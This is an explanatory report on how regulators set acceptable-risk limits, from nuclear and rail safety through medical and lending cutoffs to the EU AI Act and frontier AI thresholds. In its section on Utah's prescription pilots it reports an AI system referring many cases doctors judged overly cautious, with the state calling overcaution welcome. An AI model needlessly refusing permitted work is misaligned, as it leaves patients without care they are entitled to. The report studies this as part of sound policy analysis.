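British government departments use their own value of a statistical life, roughly £2 million in the early 2020s, when they decide which roads to improve. The safety system would therefore just about break even in an ordinary cost-benefit comparison. If the operator discounted future benefits by 1.5% a year, the prevented death would count as about 0.86 deaths, the cost per death prevented would rise to £2.3 million, and the system would narrowly fail.

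The system easily passes the gross disproportion test. At the Sizewell inquiry, British regulators suggested that costs could reach three times the benefits for risks to workers, and between two and ten times for risks to the public, depending on how high the risk was. The risk to people near the plant is at the very top of the tolerable band, so a factor of ten would be appropriate. The operator would have to buy the system at any price up to about £20 million.

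The result changes with the starting risk. If each resident's risk were only 1 in a million a year, the same system would prevent 0.01 deaths in 20 years, at a cost of £200 million per death prevented, and the operator could refuse. If the risk were 1 in 5,000, it would be above the limit for the public, and the operator could no longer refuse because of the cost. HSE says that an operator must meet such basic standards even if doing so puts it out of business.

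The vagueness of "gross disproportion" has become a political issue. In November 2025, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that the government, not individual regulators, should define the national standard for tolerable risk. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government agreed that the nuclear industry had become too cautious, and promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for nuclear employers. It planned to finalise any changes before the end of 2026. In the example above, fixing the factor at two in law would excuse the operator from any system that cost more than £4 million.

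The government's main example concerns the lower limit. It objects to a target in the regulator's guidance of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the radiation dose that a nuclear site gives to members of the public, when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 from all sources. The target appears to follow from the 1 in a million figure. By HSE's estimate for workers, one millisievert a year brings a risk of death of about 1 in 20,000 a year, so 0.02 brings

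0.02 / 20,000 = 1 in a million

By the same arithmetic, the average dose of 2.6 carries a risk of about 1 in 7,700, which would be above the limit for the public if it came from a single plant. This suggests that pressing operators to go below 0.02 adds very little safety. It does not prove that the target is wrong, because people have little choice about most natural radiation and may reasonably demand more of a company. The government says it will not change the bands themselves or the legal dose limits.

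### Two comparison rules in European transport

The European railway standard EN 50126 describes two other ways to set a limit. One is the French rule GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), which requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one.

The word "overall" lets the designer trade one danger for another. Suppose an old metro line has four deaths per 100 million journeys, three from falls onto the track and one from collisions. A new line with platform-edge doors might have one death from falls and two from collisions. It passes because its total is three, even though deaths from collisions have doubled.

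The result also depends on whether risk is measured per year or per journey. If the new line carries 200 million passengers a year and the old one carried 100 million, deaths rise from four to six a year while the risk per journey falls. GAMAB also requires a suitable system for comparison, which a designer of a wholly new kind of transport may not find. If the existing system is dangerous, the new one may be almost as dangerous. Positive risk balance, a rule of this kind for driverless cars, uses human driving as the comparison.

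The German rule is called minimum endogenous mortality, or MEM. It starts from the risk of dying of natural causes at the age when this is lowest, between about 5 and 15. The standard puts this at 2 in 10,000 a year for developed countries. A new system may add no more than about 5% of it, so the limit is

0.0002 × 0.05 = 1 in 100,000 per person per year

The choice of age makes the rule strict. A risk of 1 in 100,000 adds 5% to a ten-year-old's natural risk of dying. When HSE wrote its guidance, a 60-year-old British man had a 1 in 65 chance of dying within a year, and the same added risk would have raised that by less than 0.1%.

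The 5% comes from an assumption that each person is exposed to about 20 technical systems. Like the assumption of 100 failure conditions on an aircraft, it divides a total by a round number. If all 20 systems reached the limit, they would together add 2 in 10,000 to a child's risk of death, doubling it. MEM limits the risk each system adds, but the total stays small only if most systems are far below the limit.

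MEM's limit also changes with public health. If better medicine halved the natural death rate of children, the limit would fall to 1 in 200,000, and a train that had met the old limit might fail the new one without becoming any more dangerous.

### Four ways to justify a figure

MEM and HSE's benchmark for new nuclear stations are both 1 in 100,000 a year. This agreement is weak evidence that the figure is right, because both depend on rounded judgements. A regulator can defend such a number by citing what people have done in the past, what they say they want, the other risks they live with, or the costs and benefits.

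The engineer Chauncey Starr argued in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) that past behaviour could show how much risk people accept. He assumed that society had found a roughly acceptable balance between risk and benefit by trial and error, and used records of deaths and spending to estimate it. He measured risk as deaths per person per hour of exposure, and benefit in dollars. He concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones that bring the same benefit. He also found that the accepted risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

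The main objection to inferring acceptable risk from past behaviour is that people may lack information or alternatives, a point van Lier and colleagues raise about public acceptance. HSE's limit for workers has this weakness, because a miner who faces a 1 in 1,000 risk may live in a town with no other jobs. Past behaviour also can't show how people would respond to a new technology.

*How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and say how safe each should be. The participants thought most of the existing risks were too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption that society had already found an acceptable balance between risk and benefit. They saw little connection between an activity's current risks and its benefits. But they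 would accept higher risks from more beneficial activities, as Starr had found, and the level they accepted also depended on factors such as how well people understood the danger and how much they dreaded it.

Stated preferences are also flawed, because people's answers depend on how an interviewer words the question, and few people have a settled opinion on whether a risk should be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. A sample of 76 members of one organisation can't represent a country. Question wording and unsettled opinions also affect the value of preventing a death in the ALARP example, which depends on survey answers about very small risks.

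The most common argument for the figures in this section is comparison with risks people already accept. HSE compared its limits with traffic accidents and electrocution, while the benchmark for a new system is an old one under GAMAB and disease under MEM. The usual objection is that risks of the same size are not equally acceptable. HSE points out that people differ in how much they fear a hazard and how much choice they have about it. People also accept most risks in return for some benefit. A driver who accepts a 1 in 10,000 risk for the use of a car has no reason to accept another 1 in 10,000 from a factory that brings her no benefit.

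Cost-benefit analysis deals with this by counting what people get in return. It puts a price on life, which critics object to, but any safety budget does the same implicitly. A company that buys every measure costing up to £2 million per prevented death and refuses the rest has priced a life at £2 million. A stronger objection is that, as with the town below the dam, a total of costs and benefits does not show whether the risk is fair to the people who bear it.

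### Loss limits or moral weighing?

Most of the figures are bounded-loss limits. Once a regulator has set them, they apply to an aircraft or power station regardless of its benefits.

| Rule | Figure | Unit | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic aircraft failure | 1 in 1 billion | Per flight-hour, for each failure condition | Loss limit |
| British upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | Per year, for each person and plant | Loss limit |
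| British lower limit | 1 in 1 million | Per year, for each person | Point at which the regulator stops asking for more |
| ALARP | None | Each safety measure | Weighs cost against risk |
| US core damage | 1 in 10,000 | Per reactor-year | Loss limit |
| ONR's draft limit for 100 or more deaths | 1 in 100,000 | Per year, for each site | Loss limit |
| GAMAB | Risk of the existing system | Whole system, often per journey or kilometre | Loss limit |
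| MEM | 1 in 100,000 | Per year, for each person and system | Loss limit |

However, they limit different kinds of loss. Only ONR's limit for 100 or more deaths directly covers rare, disaster-scale losses.

ALARP is closer to a good-outcome target because the operator must keep reducing the risk as long as the gain is worth the cost. But it deliberately gives extra weight to safety. With a disproportion factor of ten, each expected death counts ten times, whereas the rule for dam collapses counted each death twice. The British system combines the two targets by requiring the operator to stay below the upper limit and, within it, to weigh costs against lives.

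The upper limit is less absolute in practice than HSE's wording suggests. ONR states in its draft that its risk figures have no legal status. An old plant that exceeds one may keep running for a time if the operator can show that it has no reasonably practicable way to cut the risk in the short term. Inspectors should then look for a plan to reduce the risk as soon as possible. ONR also warns operators not to excuse a period of high risk by averaging it over a longer one. If a plant had a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year during five weeks of repairs and almost none for the rest of the year, its average for the year would be about 1 in 10,000, but the operator would still have to justify the risk during those five weeks.

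ALARP also leaves out much of what a good-outcome target would count. Suppose an upgrade to a new nuclear station would prevent 0.1 deaths over the station's life but delay its opening by a year, during which air pollution from the gas and coal plants running in its place would kill five people. A regulator with a good-outcome target would let the station open without the upgrade. According to the UK government, ONR could not consider the wider social benefits of nuclear power as of March 2026. The government plans to change the law so that ONR can take account of climate, national security and economic growth. ONR would then have to decide how much extra risk to a station's neighbours, if any, those benefits can justify.

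## How do the costs of each kind of error set the cutoff for a decision?

The limits in aviation and nuclear power cover a whole aircraft, site or year of operation. Software that reads scans or assesses borrowers also needs a cutoff for each case, a probability above which it acts. The right cutoff depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a cancer is much worse than calling a healthy person back for a second scan, the software should flag a scan even when cancer is unlikely.

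### The cost-ratio rule

Let p be the probability that a patient is ill. C_FP is the cost of a false positive, here treating a healthy person, and C_FN is the cost of a false negative, leaving an ill person untreated. Both are measured against the right decision for that person. Treating costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average and not treating costs p × C_FN, so treatment is better when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

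which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The cutoff depends only on how many times as bad one error is as the other. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. If they are equally bad, it is 50%.

In a criminal trial, the false positive is the worse error. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10 / (10 + 1), or about 91%. Blackstone may have meant a ratio of how often the two errors happen rather than how bad they are, and these ratios can differ a lot. If each of 100 defendants were 95% likely to be guilty, a court with a 91% cutoff would convict them all, including about five innocent people,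 and acquit no one who was guilty.

The rule minimises expected cost, so it is a small-scale version of the good-outcome target. A designer with a bounded-loss target would instead set a limit, such as the ten missed cancers per 10,000 scans in the earlier hospital example, and choose the cutoff that gives the fewest false alarms without exceeding it. That choice also implies a cost ratio, even if the designer never calculates it.

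The rule also works only if the probabilities are accurate. Suppose a model reports a 5% risk for a group of patients of whom only 2% are ill. A doctor who treats them all will treat 49 healthy people for each ill one, although she meant to accept no more than 19.

### Treating, testing and screening

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this reasoning into medicine in 1975. Their treatment threshold is the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat, and it depends on how much the treatment helps people who have the disease and harms people who don't. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980) added the option of testing first, which gives two thresholds. A doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability is below the lower threshold, because even after a positive result the disease would be too unlikely to justify treatment. She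 should treat without testing if the probability is above the upper one, because even after a negative result the disease would be too likely to withhold treatment.

Take a harmless test with 90% sensitivity, meaning it detects 90% of ill people, and 95% specificity, meaning it clears 95% of healthy people. With a miss 19 times worse than a false alarm, the thresholds are

lower: (0.05 × 1) / (0.05 × 1 + 0.9 × 19) ≈ 0.3%

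upper: (0.95 × 1) / (0.95 × 1 + 0.1 × 19) ≈ 33%

A test that is expensive or risky has a narrower useful range.

If 1% of 10,000 people are ill, screening is worthwhile, since 1% lies between the two thresholds. The test finds 90 of the 100 ill people and misses 10. It also gives 495 of the 9,900 healthy people a false alarm. Only 15% of the 585 people who test positive are ill, but that is still three times the 5% cutoff. Counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 19, the errors cost

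495 × 1 + 10 × 19 = 685

Treating nobody would cost 1,900, and treating everybody 9,900.

The clinic could make the test more sensitive by also flagging less suspicious results. If sensitivity rose to 95% and specificity fell to 85%, the test would miss 5 people and give 1,485 false alarms, at a cost of 1,580. The change would prevent 5 misses but add 990 false alarms, so it would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than 198 times as bad as a false alarm.

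Doctors and patients often disagree about the ratio. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin's decision curve analysis (2006) shows whether a test is useful across a range of ratios. For each cutoff t, they calculate

net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t)

where TP is the number of ill people the test finds, FP the number of false alarms and n the number of people. The last factor converts false alarms into found cases. At a 5% cutoff, 19 false alarms cancel out one found case. The table gives the net benefit of the original test per 10,000 people.

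| Cutoff | False alarms that cancel one found case | Treat those who test positive | Treat everybody | Treat nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 | 64 | −421 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 35 | −1,000 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | −34 | −2,375 | 0 |

The test is the best of the three options at any cutoff from about 0.1% to 15%. Two doctors can therefore agree to use it even if one thinks a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm and the other thinks it is 100 times as bad. At a cutoff of 20%, the false alarms outweigh the benefit, and treating nobody is better. The curve doesn't show which ratio is right, but it does show whether disagreeing about the ratio would change the decision.

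### Pass marks for medical AI

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to detect a disease without a doctor interpreting the result. It examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The trial's pass marks, set in advance, were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics and reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

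These pass marks limit each error rate separately, so the balance between misses and false alarms depends on how common the disease is. If 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, a system that only just passed would miss 30 of them and give 140 false alarms, about five for each miss. If only 50 had it, there would be about 22 false alarms for each miss. So a clinic can't tell from the pass marks alone whether the system suits its patients.

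Some radiologists want a far stricter standard for AI that reads chest X-rays on its own. In a 2025 debate covered in the Radiological Society of North America's article *AI and Chest X-Rays*, the radiologist Eun Kyoung Hong argued that autonomy requires "zero hallucination", meaning that a report should contain nothing unsupported by the model's input, such as a comparison with an earlier scan that never took place. She estimated that 15–20% of AI-written reports contained such a statement, and the rate ranged from 5% to 55% across four models she had compared, though she expected developers to solve the problem soon. Saurabh Jha, another radiologist, argued that AI could already do the job, but 68.4% of respondents to an informal poll sided with Hong.

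A standard that allows no false statements treats every one as infinitely harmful. A standard based on the harm each error causes would set a much stricter limit on invented details that would change a patient's treatment than on those that would not.

### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has begun testing AI that renews prescriptions. State and federal law technically do not allow this, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled it did not plan to intervene. A false positive here is a renewal that a doctor would have withheld, and a false negative is a refusal or a referral to a doctor when the AI should have renewed the prescription.

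The first company, Doctronic, signed its agreement with the state in October 2025. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires doctors to check renewals before they reach a pharmacy for the first 250 patients, and after they reach it for the next 1,000. Doctors then check 5–10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists performance measures, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no level that the AI must reach.

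Later agreements do specify figures. Legion, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, needs doctors to agree with over 98% of its first 250 decisions and over 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), which summarizes three pilots announced in October, describes the rules for Nolla Health, whose AI may issue first-time acne prescriptions.

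| Company | Task | Agreement with doctors needed to advance | Rule for dangerous cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewing about 190 common drugs | No figure | Refer complex or uncertain cases to a doctor |
| Legion | Renewing psychiatric drugs | Over 98%, then over 99% | Refer at once for signs such as suicidality or mania, or for pregnancy |
| Nolla Health | New and repeat prescriptions for acne | At least 95% | Miss no "hard stop", where a patient is not qualified for the drug |

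Legion can have up to four disagreements in its first 250 decisions and still pass. If the agreement rate covers both renewals and referrals, Legion would pass with four dangerous renewals but fail with five needless referrals, because the rate counts both errors equally. Nolla's agreement corrects for this by setting a separate limit of zero for the most dangerous error, so no number of good prescriptions can make up for a missed hard stop.

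Doctronic's results after five months show that whether an AI meets a standard can depend on how the regulator counts disagreement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the figures, which come from the company's own doctors. Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 720 and referred 280 to a doctor. The first doctor to review the 720 agreed with 91% and wanted more information about the other 65 or so. But either the first doctor or a second one approved 97% of the 720. The 91% figure would fail both Legion's and Nolla's standards, while 97% would meet Nolla's but not Legion's.

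Doctors also disagree with each other, so a good doctor might be as unable as an AI to reach a pass mark of 99%. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah office now expects companies to publish how often AI and doctors disagree, alongside a measured rate of disagreement among doctors.

Doctors judged about 87 of Doctronic's 280 referrals (31%) to be overly cautious. The state responded that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. It therefore considered a wrong renewal worse than a needless referral. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more, which would move the cutoff. If a wrong renewal is nine times as bad as a needless referral, avoiding all 87 referrals would be worthwhile only if it caused fewer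 than ten extra wrong renewals.

The company may weigh these errors differently than its patients do, because approvals bring in money. It charged $4 per renewal at launch, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review). This is a reason to require state approval for any change to the cutoff.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the risk of wrong renewals against the harm to people who go without their medicine. It cites an estimate that failure to take medication as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Faster renewals could prevent only some of these deaths, because people also miss doses when they forget or can't afford the drug. About three months into the pilot, the office's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety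 incidents and no robust evidence of benefits. Without that evidence, the state could not quantify the cost of a false negative.

The memorandum recommends stricter rules for riskier drugs. Doctronic should stop renewing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Before renewing three drugs that prevent blood clots, it should ask about signs of bleeding and refer anyone who reports one. This follows the cost-ratio rule, under which the AI should be 90% sure before it renews if a wrong renewal is nine times as bad as a needless delay, and 99.5% sure if it is 199 times as bad. Delay is also more dangerous with these drugs because a patient who runs out could have a stroke, so a fast referral is much better than a refusal.

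In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the program's immediate suspension, partly out of concern that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Agreement rates could miss this error, because the reviewing doctors relied on the information the AI had gathered. The state did not suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that its task was to evaluate whether a company can use AI "safely enough" to merit temporary relief, and pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every refill.

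### Cutoffs in lending and pretrial release

A lender usually sets its own cutoff from its own costs. If it earns $1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $9,000 on a default, it should refuse anyone whose risk of default exceeds

1,000 / (1,000 + 9,000) = 10%

The 10% cutoff leaves out the harm to applicants the lender wrongly refuses. If each of them loses $2,000, for example by having to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, the total cost of a wrong refusal is $3,000 and the cutoff rises to 25%. Lending to applicants with a risk between 10% and 25% loses the lender money on average, but refusing them does more harm than good overall.

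In pretrial decisions, several people may shape the cutoff without anyone stating how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Judges in Broward County, Florida, decided how to use scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe, ranked defendants against a reference group on a scale from 1 to 10, and labelled scores of 5 to 7 medium risk and 8 to 10 high risk. A cutoff of 5 therefore includes about 60% of the reference group, regardless of how harmful a needless detention is.

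In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared defendants' scores with their records for the two years after scoring. It chose its own cutoff, counting a score of 5 or more as a prediction that someone would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 5 or more, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Scored 4 or less, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
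| Reoffended, among those who scored 5 or more | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased, because Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely to get a high score. Northpointe replied that a high score meant about the same for both groups, as the last row shows. Both descriptions of the data are correct. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) showed that the false positive rate (FPR) must satisfy

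FPR = b / (1 − b) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of high scorers reoffend (the positive predictive value) and 40% of reoffenders are scored low (the false negative rate). If half of the first group reoffends, its false positive rate is 40%. If 40% of the second group reoffends, its false positive rate is about 27%. In Broward County, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. When reoffending rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool can't equalise the positive predictive value, the false negative rate and the false positive rate.

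A court could equalise the false positive rates by using a higher cutoff for Black defendants, but it would then treat people with the same estimated risk differently. The records also measure crime imperfectly. If police watch one group more closely, more of its offences will appear in the data, and the tool will overestimate that group's risk relative to others.

A cutoff of 5 on Broward's scores implies a ratio far below Blackstone's ten. Of the Black and white defendants who scored 5 or more, about 62% reoffended within two years, so the risk for someone right at the cutoff was probably lower. A judge who detained everyone with those scores would be treating a needless detention as at most about 1.6 times as bad as a missed reoffender. Pretrial detention is usually shorter than a prison sentence, which might justify a lower ratio. But two years is much longer than most defendants wait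 for trial, so the 62% figure overstates how many crimes detention would prevent.

### When to hand a case to a person

Handing a case to a person is like ordering a test. It has a cost, and it helps only if it might change the decision. If the system has a probability p of being wrong, a reviewer would prevent a share s of the resulting losses, and each loss is L, the review is worth its cost k when

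p × s × L > k

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, apply similar reasoning to a whole system. Their formula is

E[loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability of a failure, P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm at automation level A, and E[S | H] is the average loss when harm occurs. The automation level runs from 0 to 1 and is the highest of three scores, for how far the system decides alone, how hard it is to override and how slowly people notice failures. A system whose failures go unnoticed for weeks can therefore have a high automation level even when a person approves each decision. The best level has the lowest total cost of automation, oversight and expected losses.

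One of their examples is a lender that handles 1,000 applications a month, with a failure in 3% of decisions and an average loss of $50,000 when a failure causes harm. With little human oversight, 85% of failures go through. With human review, 15% do. The expected losses per decision are

0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275

0.03 × 0.15 × $50,000 = $225

Review costs $100,000 a month, or $100 per decision, which leaves a net saving of $950 per decision. All these inputs are invented for illustration. The next table shows how much each one would have to change, with the others unchanged, before review cost more than it saved.

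| Assumption | Value in the example | Review stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 3% of decisions | Below about 0.29% |
| Average loss | $50,000 | Below about $4,800 |
| Failures that get past reviewers | 15% | Above about 78% |
| Cost of review | $100 per decision | Above $1,050 |

The result depends heavily on the average loss. Srivastava and Sah's figure of $50,000, which covers fines, legal costs and damage to the lender's reputation, seems high for a typical error in a loan decision. At $5,000, the figure in the opening lending example, the expected loss per decision would be $127.50 without review and $22.50 with it, so review would save only $5 after its cost. Counting the harm to applicants would make review more valuable.

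A lender can do better by reviewing only the riskier applications. Suppose the average loss per failure is $5,000, and the system can identify 200 applications with a 13% chance of failure, while the other 800 have a 0.5% chance. The average is still 3%. Reviewing the 200 costs $20,000 and prevents $91,000 of losses, while reviewing the other 800 costs $80,000 and prevents only $14,000. The lender should send the first group to reviewers and automate the second, which leaves it $66,000 a month better off than reviewing everything.

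The least certain assumption is that reviewers let only 15% of failures through. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) simulated how often people follow wrong AI advice. For novices on complex tasks, the AI had to be about 89% accurate to keep the final error rate under 10%. At that accuracy, the AI is wrong in 10.6% of cases and the novices in 10%, so they catch only about 6% of its errors. If the lender's reviewers did no better, review would not pay for itself.

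These figures do not transfer directly to loan officers or nurses, because Tajima fitted the model to experiments in which online workers predicted the outcomes of speed dates, and assumed the effects of experience and complexity instead of estimating them from those data. But one of the experiments suggests that people can be poor at judging when to trust an AI. Participants agreed with it 64% of the time when it was 50% accurate, and 66% of the time when it was 80% accurate.

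Reviewers can also add errors, which the lending example ignores. Tajima's second model covers this:

error rate = R × (1 − A) + (1 − R) × (1 − c)

In this formula, R is how often the reviewer follows the AI, A is now the AI's accuracy, and c is the reviewer's accuracy when deciding alone. If the AI is 97% accurate, the reviewer is 90% accurate, and she overrides it at random in a fifth of cases, the error rate rises from 3% to 4.4%. Review helps only if the reviewer overrides the AI mainly when it is wrong, for example because she can phone the applicant to check a suspicious income figure.

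Srivastava and Sah also assume that the level of automation does not affect the failure rate. They accept that this may be false, since a company might test a fully automated system more carefully, or such a system might handle more unusual cases. If full automation led the lender to test more thoroughly and failures fell from 3% to 0.5% as a result, the expected loss without review would be about $213 per decision. That is less than the $225 with review at the original failure rate, even before adding the cost of the reviewers.

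## How much risk do AI laws and developers' safety policies accept?

The EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems to keep the remaining risk acceptable, but leaves them to work out how much risk that is. It sets no numerical limit like aviation's one in a billion per flight-hour. Developers of the most capable models also have safety policies, which mostly list the model abilities that would make the developer act and include little about how much harm it would accept.

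### What the EU and US texts require

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. The main rule on risk is in the European Commission's *Article 9*, the official text as of July 2026. It requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to take measures so that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". This applies to each hazard and to the system as a whole, so a provider can't judge a system with 50 hazards acceptable just because the risk from each one is small.

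The article gives no number and does not specify who makes the judgment. In practice, the provider usually judges first, because most providers certify their own systems.

Article 9 does require numbers for testing. The provider must set metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, then test the system against them. Suppose one maker of hiring software sets a limit of 1% on the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected, and a competitor sets 5%. With 20,000 qualified applicants a year, those limits would allow 200 and 1,000 wrongful rejections. Both companies set a threshold in advance, so a regulator who objected to the second would have to show that 5% does not suit the purpose. The SEC also lets brokers choose their own trading limits, but a broker that chooses badly loses its own money first, whereas applicants bear the loss from a badly chosen hiring threshold.

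The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. It "does not prescribe risk tolerance", the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear, because tolerance depends on how the AI is used. Koessler and colleagues point out that NIST recommends that companies define their tolerances but gives little guidance on how.

### "As far as possible"

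The European Commission's 2021 first draft of the AI Act was stricter and would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) called this unworkable because a provider can always add one more safety measure, and the draft gave no principle for deciding when to stop.

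Their evidence came from medical devices, where European law already used the same phrase. In 2010 the Commission objected to a technical standard that let manufacturers take costs into account. A clarification to the standard then ruled out economic considerations. Device certifiers said they were unsure where to stop reducing risk, and one consultant advised manufacturers to put their cost calculations in a separate document. Certifiers came to accept "state of the art" measures as proof of compliance, and "state of the art" seems to have meant little more than good industry practice. Manufacturers therefore kept weighing costs, and the strict wording encouraged them to hide it.

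Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a rule that openly compares costs with benefits and favours safety, such as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses 100 applicants a year, which costs each of them €2,000, and the lender could take three further measures.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Refusals prevented | Harm prevented | Required by ordinary cost-benefit analysis? | Required by ALARP with a factor of ten? | Required "as far as possible"? |
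|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy better income data | €10,000 | 50 | €100,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Add a second model as a check | €100,000 | 25 | €50,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Investigate every refusal by hand | €10 million | 5 | €10,000 | No | No | Yes |

The final Act requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible", a phrase from the European Parliament's version that replaced "as far as possible". The duty covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or development, or by providing technical information, and the measures must be "appropriate and targeted".

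This meets part of the criticism, but lawmakers left out the Parliament's requirement that acceptability be judged reasonably, its proposal to weigh safety measures against a system's benefits, and its call to involve experts and outside stakeholders where relevant. Article 9 does not mention cost either. Investigating every refusal by hand is technically feasible, so a literal reading could still require it, although a reading that stressed "appropriate" would excuse the lender. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting acceptable residual risk through ALARP and the principles of precaution and proportionality, which would support the more lenient reading.

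Technical standards could have supplied the figure that the law omits. Fraser and Bello y Villarino worried about leaving this to standards committees, which consist mostly of people from the technology industry with little experience of human rights. The European standards bodies circulated a draft for comment in May (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). According to a summary by the German standards body (DIN, *AI Risk Management*), providers must establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". DIN took public comments until 11 November 2026, so the text may still change. The provider currently has to choose the figure under both the law and the draft standard.

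Providers also have more time to decide what risk is acceptable. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in July 2026. The Commission's updated text marks no changes to the test of acceptable risk in Article 9.

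### Risk thresholds or capability thresholds?

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which the severe risks of a frontier model would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The companies could define the thresholds by a model's abilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways, and most of the policies that followed use abilities.

Koessler and colleagues see advantages in stating the acceptable risk as well. A company can measure the risks from hacking and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths. With separate capability thresholds, it might accept ten times as much risk from one as from the other without noticing. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable once it has a finished model to sell.

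The main difficulty with risk limits is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, so the estimates depend on models and expert judgement. A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the figures, or that companies have different experts estimate each step of an attack, such as acquiring a biological agent or releasing it.

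This is why they want risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. The company first decides how much risk to accept, then models how a given capability could lead to harm, and finds the level at which the risk would exceed that limit.

Suppose a company will accept a rise of at most 0.1 percentage points in the annual chance that terrorists acquire a biological weapon. Its analysts think five groups try each year, each with a 0.1% chance of success. A model that summarises textbooks would raise each group's chance to 0.11%, adding about 0.05 points in total, which is within the limit. A model that can correct mistakes in laboratory work would raise each chance to 0.5%, adding about 2 points. The company should therefore set its capability threshold at or below that ability, and its safeguards would have to stop 95% of the groups from getting this help.

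The calculation shows the company's assumptions, but the accuracy of the result depends on them. If 50 groups try each year, the same safeguards would leave a rise of about 1 point, ten times the limit. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them. For example, a company whose estimate exceeds the limit could be required to notify its board or a regulator, or to commission further tests from outsiders.

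A company also has to specify the baseline it compares the risk with. Suppose five companies release models one after another, and each release raises the yearly chance of a disastrous cyberattack by 0.1 percentage points from its previous level. Each would stay within a limit of 0.2 points, but together they would raise the chance by 0.5 points. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to do so.

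Other industries do not offer an obvious figure to copy. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

### The EU Code of Practice

Developers of frontier models have separate duties under the AI Act. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed while Meta refused.

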